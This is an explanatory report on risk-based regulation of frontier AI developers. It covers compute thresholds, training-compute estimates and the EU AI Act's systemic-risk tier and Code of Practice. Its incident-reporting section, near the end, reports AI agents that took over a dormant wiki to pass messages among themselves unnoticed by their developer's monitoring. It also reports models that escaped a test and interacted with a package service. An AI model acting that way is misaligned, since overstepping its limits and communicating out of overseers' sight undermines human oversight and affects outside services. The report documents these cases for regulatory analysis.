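# Risk-based regulation of frontier AI developers in the United States, the European Union and Japan

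## What risk-based regulation of frontier AI developers means

Risk-based regulation means writing and enforcing rules so that duties are heavier when the harm they are meant to prevent is more likely or more severe. In artificial intelligence, it has led governments to put the heaviest duties on frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, and to ask much less of everyone else. Each law has its own test for which companies count as frontier developers, and much of the dispute over these laws is about that test.

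The OECD's *Risk-based regulation* (2021) gives the usual definition of risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how large and severe it would be. A hazard is the possible harm alone, with no estimate of its likelihood. The EU's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same words. The OECD supports regulating by risk because inspectors and budgets are limited, businesses cannot know or follow an unlimited number of rules, and repeated studies have found that people comply less when they regard controls as excessive. However, the term "risk-based" is often used more loosely than this definition implies. In the OECD's survey of 39 jurisdictions, 28 required a risk assessment for at least some new rules, but only 14 required any quantitative analysis in it.

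The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III, applies this method to chemical plants. It lists dangerous substances and sets two thresholds by weight for most of them. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine enters the lower tier, and one with 25 tonnes enters the upper tier. The thresholds are 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes for phosgene, a far more poisonous gas, and 500 and 5,000 tonnes for methanol. An addition rule covers sites where no single substance reaches a tier's threshold. The operator divides each quantity by its threshold and adds up the results for substances with the same type of hazard, and a total of 1 or more puts the site in the tier. A plant with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 0.36 tonnes of phosgene scores 15/25 + 0.36/0.75 = 1.08, so it belongs in the upper tier although neither gas would put it there alone.

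Operators in both tiers must notify the authorities and write an accident-prevention policy, according to the think tank IEEP (2022). Upper-tier operators must also produce a safety report and an internal emergency plan, and the authorities draw up an external plan for the surrounding area. Tonnage measures hazard, and upper-tier operators consider likelihood afterwards, when they analyse in the safety report how an accident could happen. The directive covers more than 11,000 installations, and the European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) puts major accidents at under 22 a year from 2019 to 2022.

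Nobody has figures for frontier AI comparable to those for chlorine, where regulators know what a tonne can do and have accidents to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that experts disagree about how to identify the risks of the most capable AI models, how to measure them and when they will arise. Ball and Ramakrishnan think reducing this uncertainty is arguably the chief task of a regulatory regime for now. On that view, requiring developers to disclose what they know can be worthwhile even before anyone can estimate the probability of harm.

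### The technical vocabulary

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called model weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 3.3. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private and sold access to the model over the internet. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset, to change how it behaves. It can remove safeguards, and the original developer has no technical way to prevent this after an open-weight release.

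Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. It differs from a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. A capability evaluation tests what a trained model can do, for instance how well it finds flaws in software or whether it gives real help towards developing a biological weapon.

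A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their own products. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. In May 2026 Sexton listed seven, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Any such list goes out of date within months, so a statute needs a test that does not depend on names.

### Tiers of uses, models and developers

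Governments can attach risk tiers to three different things, and the European Union's AI Act began with uses. Recital 26 of its preamble ties the type and content of the rules to "the intensity and scope of the risks". *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Coringrato, 2025) describes the Act's four tiers. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, under strict conditions. Chatbots and some other systems must inform people that they are dealing with AI. The rest, a large group that includes AI in video games, carries almost no duties. In 2026, the European Union amended the Act to narrow the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk, because the old wording risked covering more systems than the risk-based approach justified.

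Assigning risk tiers by use works tolerably well for a program that sorts job applications, because the program has one use with a recognisable risk. A general-purpose model can draft a job advertisement, write software and explain a virology paper, so its tier would change from one request to the next. Legislators would also have to list the dangerous uses in advance, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that they can, since more capable models may make new activities possible.

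Rules on use would also make businesses that buy access to a model responsible for some faults they can neither detect nor repair. Some of the harms that worry people most, such as a model deceiving its users, would originate in training, before those businesses use the model.

Supporters of use-based rules reply that these leave developers free to experiment. But the rules may be more burdensome than they seem, because they shift the paperwork to a much larger number of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users of AI that affects access to jobs, loans or essentials such as housing, insurance and healthcare. On their reading, a firm that merely advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because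 the platform's algorithm decides who sees the post. They are critics interpreting a badly drafted definition, which a tighter bill could avoid, and they do not want to abolish rules on use. Sexton, from the other side, argues that products that let a model operate a computer are systems in their own right, with risks that rules on frontier models will not cover.

The second option is to tier the models, so that the heavier duties apply to any model above a threshold, however its customers use it. The EU does this for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and California and New York use 10^26. The duties apply to the company that can change the model, which answers the objection about timing.

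Some dangers do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a developer that lets a foreign state steal a valuable algorithm, and one whose poor vetting of staff lets an insider sabotage its safety systems. They also imagine a company with two models, a very capable one that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker one that has it. Together, the two could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone. Seveso III covers the comparable situation for chemicals with its addition rule, but a compute threshold applied to each model separately has no equivalent.

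The third option is to sort developers into tiers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, only as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The duties would then extend to the company's security, staff and internal use of models. Companies change more slowly than models, so the threshold should need revising less often.

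Bank supervisors already work this way. Under the method in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, large banks report a set of indicators, and supervisors combine these into a score and put banks above a cut-off into buckets with rising capital requirements. The November 2026 list has 29 banks, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026), and Japan's Mitsubishi UFJ moved down from the second bucket to the first. On the scale in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese report on the same list, that move lowers its extra capital requirement from 1.5% to 1%.

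Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, are wary of developer tiers. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. The researchers note that Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by ordinary measures such as head count, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek built influential models as a small firm. The same measures would cover a very large company in another industry that is only trying out AI. Most of these objections concern general measures of company size and would largely not apply to a test based only on AI spending. The DeepSeek example is harder to answer, because a developer that reaches the frontier cheaply would fall below a spending threshold and might well fall below a compute threshold too.

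### The four choices in a tiered scheme

Whichever of the three a government tiers, it has to settle four questions:

1. Whom does the scheme cover?
2. Which harms count?
3. What measurement places a developer in a tier?
4. What must each tier do?

Whom a law covers depends partly on their place in the supply chain. The original developer is the obvious candidate, but a second company may fine-tune the model and a third may sell a product built on it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want different duties for the first developer and for those who modify its work. Lawmakers also have to decide whether to cover developers abroad and models that a company uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of internal use is a developer that sets a powerful model to trade on the financial markets.

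The content of a risk-based law depends largely on which harms it targets. SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and with damage above $500 million. HB 1709 dealt with unfair treatment in areas such as hiring and lending. Both bills concerned AI but otherwise had almost nothing in common. The EU uses the term "systemic risk" and the US state laws use "catastrophic risk", and the two terms do not cover the same set of harms. Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing a measurement that suits the aim. Head count or revenue may be enough if the aim is to spare start-ups, but evaluation results are a better fit for preventing misuse of a dangerous ability.

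Laws usually use a measurement as a threshold, placing heavier duties on anyone who exceeds a fixed value. Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidate measurements into four categories, which differ in how early their values can be known.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When it becomes known | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Head count, revenue | Before training | Misses small but influential developers |
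| The cost of the model | Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | Weak guide to risk |
| The model's abilities | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After development | Little agreement on which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not have the data |

Training compute became the common choice because it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes, and because it is fairly easy to define and check. It also spares small developers, who cannot afford the largest training runs. Training compute has become a weaker guide to capability because newer models gain much of their ability from the computing they do while answering a question, which it does not include. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be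 used alone and may work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look.

Measuring dangerous abilities directly is better in principle, but if a bad test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn. A related problem arises when companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI rules in New York that left this decision to the regulated companies, with the risk that hardly any would conclude the rules apply to them. One remedy is designation, in which an authority places a named model or developer in a tier even though it has not crossed the numerical threshold. Bank supervisors have a similar power to move a bank to another category regardless of its score.

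The duties can range from publishing a document to obtaining permission before release, with written safety plans, incident reports, outside audits and security requirements in between. The duties and the threshold can concern different things. For example, a law can cover a company because of one model's training compute and then regulate the company's conduct as a whole. The timing of classification limits which duties are possible, since a developer that learns only after release that it is in the upper tier cannot go back and take more care over its training data.

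As of December 2026, the EU's duties for general-purpose models are binding and enforceable. In the United States, the duties come mainly from state law. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with frontier safety statutes in August, when Congress was still weighing bills. Japan's first binding rules are still in draft, as an amendment to its AI Promotion Act.

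## The training-compute threshold of the 2023 US executive order

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the California and New York laws comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with compute above that threshold. It also placed reporting duties on cloud companies hosting clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had network links above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10^26 threshold. A real training run would take longer because the chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

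No model on the market had used 10^26 FLOP of training compute when Biden signed the order, as Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The first model known to have done so was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, a month after President Donald Trump revoked the order.

By then, state bills had adopted the number. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined it with a training cost of at least $100 million. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use 10^26, as does the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the figure in most state bills to Biden's order. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the figure.

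The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk. According to CSIS, the EU's negotiators were writing their rules on frontier models at about the same time and used the American figure as a benchmark. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold therefore covered a model that was already on sale in 2023, while the American one could cover only later models.

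### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, producing the model's output takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per parameter, for a total of about six.

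Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all of its parameters. It has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25. The small gap arises because the training data contained slightly more than 15 trillion tokens. The model used nearly four times the European threshold and would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach the American threshold.

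DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its network contains many smaller sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active for any one token, and only the active ones count in the rule:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This matches the figure that DeepSeek reported. It is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the US one. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

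The rule is only useful to people who know both numbers. According to Stanford HAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems. Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute from the hardware instead, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of that time the chips spent doing useful work. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from its training hardware and the duration of the run.

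When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models with known compute, then reads off the compute that would match the unknown model's score. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, an error that can put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold. For Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

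Estimates in the main database also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI considers its "confident" figures accurate within a factor of three and its "speculative" ones within a factor of thirty.

### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. The detailed list from that period has 33 entries. Eight of these, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It also named 22 other models that were probably below that level but that it could not confidently rule out.

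In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The total of about 18 is well below the 33 counted a year earlier. A model's training compute does not fall after training, so the two counts must differ in which models they include. CSIS may have counted only models with a numerical compute estimate.

The two counts also differ on which models exceed the US threshold of 10^26, and only Grok 3 is above it in both. CSIS's three are Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The 2025 list, which predates Grok 4, puts GPT-4.5 below the threshold, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above it, on a speculative estimate.

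All three models in CSIS's top group date from 2025. The group does not include Anthropic's Mythos, which had a restricted release in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet the largest run it knows of is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. It seems much more likely that developers have stopped publishing the information needed for an estimate than that nobody has crossed 10^26 since Grok 4.

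This also makes forecasts hard to check. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. The three models known in May 2026 are far short of that, but the projection was based on models with a known compute figure. Even in 2023, when companies disclosed more, only 44 of 70 notable base models had one.

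A law can still apply to developers despite the gap in public data, because they know their own figures, but outsiders cannot tell who is covered. From public estimates, CSIS concluded that a test of 10^26 FLOP plus $500 million in revenue would cover only xAI and OpenAI. Few people would leave Anthropic and Google out of a frontier tier, and the two companies' internal figures may well show that they meet the test.

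### The case for compute

A developer has to decide before training how much compute to buy, so a regulator can use that amount to require an audit or a risk assessment before the run begins, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes. The few companies able to afford a frontier run would face this requirement only once or twice a year. Even a run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars with current hardware, according to Epoch AI.

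Ansari adds that compute leaves physical traces. Large training runs need buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide, and governments can restrict who buys the chips. Neither is true of an algorithm or a dataset, which people can copy at almost no cost.

Another argument for a compute threshold is administrative. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would prefer to define the frontier by what AI systems can do, but they accept that an imperfect proxy such as compute is often easier to administer and explain, and lets companies predict whether a rule will apply to them.

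### Objections to compute thresholds

The most common objection is that training becomes more efficient, so developers can reach the same capability with less compute each year. Maldonado points out that a fixed threshold will catch weaker models as spending rises and miss capable ones as methods improve. DeepSeek, for example, built its influential reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute was a third of the EU's threshold. A bigger training run also does not guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

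Governments can deal with the first problem by raising the threshold, but doing so makes the second problem worse. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, and California's law calls for an annual reassessment. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is harder to handle because the small model picks up much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, which CSIS says was probably a response to DeepSeek's R1. Legislators later removed the clause. CSIS suggests they realised that naming one technique would miss small, powerful models made in other ways.

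Even without a special clause, someone has to decide how much of the large model's compute to count toward the small model's total. The large model used a lot of compute in its own training and some more in producing the outputs. Counting all of it would put many modest models over the threshold, while counting none would make the threshold easy to avoid. Bommasani and colleagues mention the same accounting problem for synthetic data, which is training text written by a model.

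A count of training compute leaves out run-time compute, which could make a very large difference to what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that compensates at run time, for instance by producing many answers and choosing the best. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the trade-off will vary by task. But even a tenfold gap would matter, because neither Biden's order nor the EU's threshold accounts for run-time compute.

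Developers also do more training after the main run, which has made any threshold that counts only the main run less useful. Much of this later work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Brundage and colleagues say that it has grown in importance relative to the main run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. A law can partly address this problem by counting compute from all stages of training, as the EU does. A count that covers only the training of the finished model would still omit failed runs and experiments.

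All of this assumes that developers report their compute truthfully. Ansari finds that neither the EU, the US nor the UK has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has reported its compute correctly, or reported every large run. The quickest remedy would be to use cloud providers' billing records, which already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records do not cover companies that train in their own data centres, as several of the largest do, and a customer could split a run between providers. Counters built into the chips would be more thorough, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

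### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these objections and reply, as Bommasani and colleagues do, that compute is only a first filter and not a measure of risk. *Beyond Training* likewise calls it a useful pre-screen that cannot replace rules on what happens after training.

The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold. Their developers have to do some paperwork, but a second review can exempt the models. The EU, for instance, lets a developer argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could grant exemptions quickly.

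A compute filter works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because it gives regulators no reason to look at them. Newsom made this point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those it covered. Epoch AI's search supports part of this concern. It found no models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio or game-playing, so a biology model capable of helping to design a pathogen would very probably be below both thresholds. A regulator who uses compute as a filter therefore needs another way to bring models into the tier, such as designation, and a way to learn which small models to designate.

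A compute threshold used as a filter should lead to a further test, but in most of the US state laws, crossing 10^26 FLOP is enough to make a model a frontier model, and the only other test concerns the developer's revenue. Whether this is a serious flaw depends on the duties the law imposes. A rough test may be good enough if developers only have to publish a safety framework and report incidents, but it would be much harder to justify if the government could block a release.

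### Other measurements

Legislators have tried or considered at least six alternatives to training compute.

| Metric | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $100 million in SB 1047 | Expensive training runs | Capable models that were cheap to train |
| Research spending | $1 billion a year, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest | Experiments and unreleased models | Firms that catch up cheaply |
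| Revenue | $500 million a year in California | Firms that can afford to comply | Well-funded laboratories with few sales |
| Users | 45 million a month, in the EU's rules for online platforms | Harm that grows with use | Models used only inside a company |
| Benchmark scores | Test results, which the EU may consider in a designation | Capable models of any size | Abilities that nobody tested |
| Distance from the leading model | No more than a year behind | The current frontier, wherever it is | Specialised models |

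Training cost has most of the weaknesses of compute and some of its own. As chips get cheaper for the same amount of work, a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more compute, even if nobody amends it. Bommasani and colleagues also think monetary cost is difficult to compare between developers. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly cost only $6 million, but CSIS notes that the overall compute costs leading up to it seem to have been much higher. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, tries to account for this by covering a model only if it cost more than $5 million in compute and its developer spent more than $100 million on developing models over the previous 12 months.

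A threshold based on research spending would also cover the experiments that a count of the final run leaves out. Spending figures are seldom public, but Epoch AI obtained them for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. It wanted to know whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, which would let them stay under a spending threshold. MiniMax's figures fit this idea, but Z.ai's do not. Epoch AI considers the evidence inconclusive because it could compare only three companies.

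Revenue is easier to verify, since large companies have audited accounts. But it is a weak indicator of danger, and the states use it mainly to exempt smaller developers from the heavier duties. A new laboratory with billions from investors but no product yet would have no revenue, even if its models were highly capable.

The number of users is a reasonable guide to harms that spread through ordinary use, such as a fault in a model that thousands of businesses depend on. Bommasani and colleagues note that the kind of use also matters, since a model that helps decide who gets a job or a flat can do more harm per user than one that writes poems. User counts are less useful for weapons or cyberattacks, where one malicious user may be enough, and for models that developers keep for internal use, which have no outside users.

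Benchmark scores come closer than compute to what legislators care about. They also have the little-noticed advantage that outsiders with access to a model can repeat a test, whereas checking a compute figure requires the developer's computing records. Bommasani and colleagues hope that government testing institutes and the companies' own safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, will lead to some consensus about which evaluations to trust.

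The last option in the table avoids fixed numbers. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition, which covers models that outperform everything in wide use for at least 12 months. Neither definition needs updating as models improve, but the number of models covered depends on the pace of progress. If progress stalls, few models will beat last year's best and the tier will nearly empty, although the models in use will be no safer. A developer may also find it hard to know in advance whether it will be covered, because that depends on what its competitors release.

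Both definitions rely on general ability, so they miss specialised models, as compute does. Brundage and colleagues suggest using one threshold for general capability and others for particular dangers, with a model covered if it meets any of them. Maldonado would have Congress assign the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, to write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The EU already combines metrics to some extent. Besides compute, its regulator can consider a model's size, training data, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

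## The European Union's systemic-risk tier

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. All providers of these models have basic documentation and disclosure duties, and providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have four more. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

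### What separates the tiers

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give an indicative threshold. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose the figure as roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives nearly the same result for 15 trillion tokens:

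6 × (1 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^22 FLOP

Training compute alone does not determine whether the rules cover a model. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech. It falls outside the rules because it can do only one kind of task.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give usable information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

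A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward the total, as well as the main training run. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

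Systemic risk covers more kinds of harm than catastrophic risk does under the US state laws. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale. Disinformation could qualify even if it caused no deaths or property damage. According to the same document, some models behind the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for instance because very many people use them.

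### How a model enters the upper tier

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so under the guidelines, they should estimate the total before the main training run begins. A company that commits enough chips for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP should notify the Commission at that point, before the model exists.

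With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It has to prove this, for example with test results showing that the model is well behind the leading ones. If the evidence does not persuade the Commission, the model stays in the tier. Under the guidelines, the duties still apply while the Commission considers the case.

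The Commission can also designate a model itself when it discovers that the developer should have reported it. It can do the same for a model below 10^25 FLOP whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, compute, test results, reach, types of input and output, autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

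The European Commission relies partly on a scientific panel to find such models, and the panel can send it a formal alert. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the panel, in fields that include cyberattack risks and compute measurement.

The Commission can therefore designate some of the models that a compute filter misses, but only general-purpose ones. It could not designate a biology model that helps to design pathogens but does little else, however dangerous it was.

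### Companies that modify someone else's model

Thousands of companies fine-tune models that others have built, and the Commission did not want to treat them all as developers. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. That threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.

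A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant tier's threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk tier and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. This substitute can be much stricter than the usual rule. For example, a company modifying Llama 3.1 405B without knowing its training compute would reach the substitute threshold with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the usual one.

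Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to these amounts, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would qualify for now. The ratio is a sensible way to spare small businesses, but it is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of the original compute. Responsibility for that risk remains largely with the original developer. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, which is hard for a company that publishes its weights.

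### The four added duties

Article 55 of the Act sets out the upper tier's duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

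Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to fill in the detail, much of which these phrases leave open, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the upper tier. Developers who sign it must write a safety framework and, for each model, a report to the AI Office on the risks they found and how they dealt with them. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others.

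The developer defines its own tiers for each risk. Under the Code, these should be measurable and based mainly on what the model can do. For biological weapons, a developer might put a model in one tier if it adds little to what a novice can find online, and in a higher tier if it helps a novice through the difficult laboratory steps. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer then sets acceptance criteria, which specify the safeguards and margin of safety that would make the risk in each tier tolerable. If a model fails them, the developer must reduce the risk before going ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale.

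The law determines which models enter the systemic-risk tier, but developers largely decide how much risk is acceptable within it. Operators of chemical plants have no such choice over the tonnage thresholds in the EU's rules. A fixed legal limit on AI risk would have been hard to defend because so little is known about the probability of these harms. Without one, however, two developers with equally dangerous models can reach different conclusions and both follow the Code, provided that each can justify its criteria to the AI Office.

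Outside evaluation is one check on this. The Code requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model as well as the developer's own staff, with two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is at least as safe as another model that has already been through the full process.
- The developer searched early for suitable evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

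The exception for similar models avoids a lot of repeated work on minor releases. The exception for a failed search is easier to abuse because the developer judges who is qualified, although the AI Office can ask how the developer searched.

The developer must state which kinds of attackers its cybersecurity is meant to keep out, and these must include outside criminals and insiders. The protection should increase as its models become more capable.

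### Incident reports

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

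The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The scheme works best for incidents with a clear victim. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, took over a dormant German-language wiki. They wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months, partly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so none of the deadlines clearly applied. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI filed a report but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported promptly.

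Outside researchers discovered the wiki, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. Any duty to report an incident depends on the company noticing it. In another case, OpenAI knew about the incident and still did not report it. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about models that escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

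The EU's reporting duty may cover more events than the American ones. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover events like the wiki takeover.

### Who signed the Code

By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's August 2025 list included no Chinese developers.

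A company that refuses to sign the Code stays in the tier. Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as Google, but it must show compliance by other means. The guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and they warn that non-signatories may get more requests for information. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it can take their commitments into account when setting a fine.

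The main benefit of signing the code of practice is predictability, because signing gives a company neither immunity nor a legal presumption that it complies. Only a harmonised European standard would create that presumption. Predictability matters more to a company that releases models often than to one that rarely sells a model in Europe.

### Powers and staff

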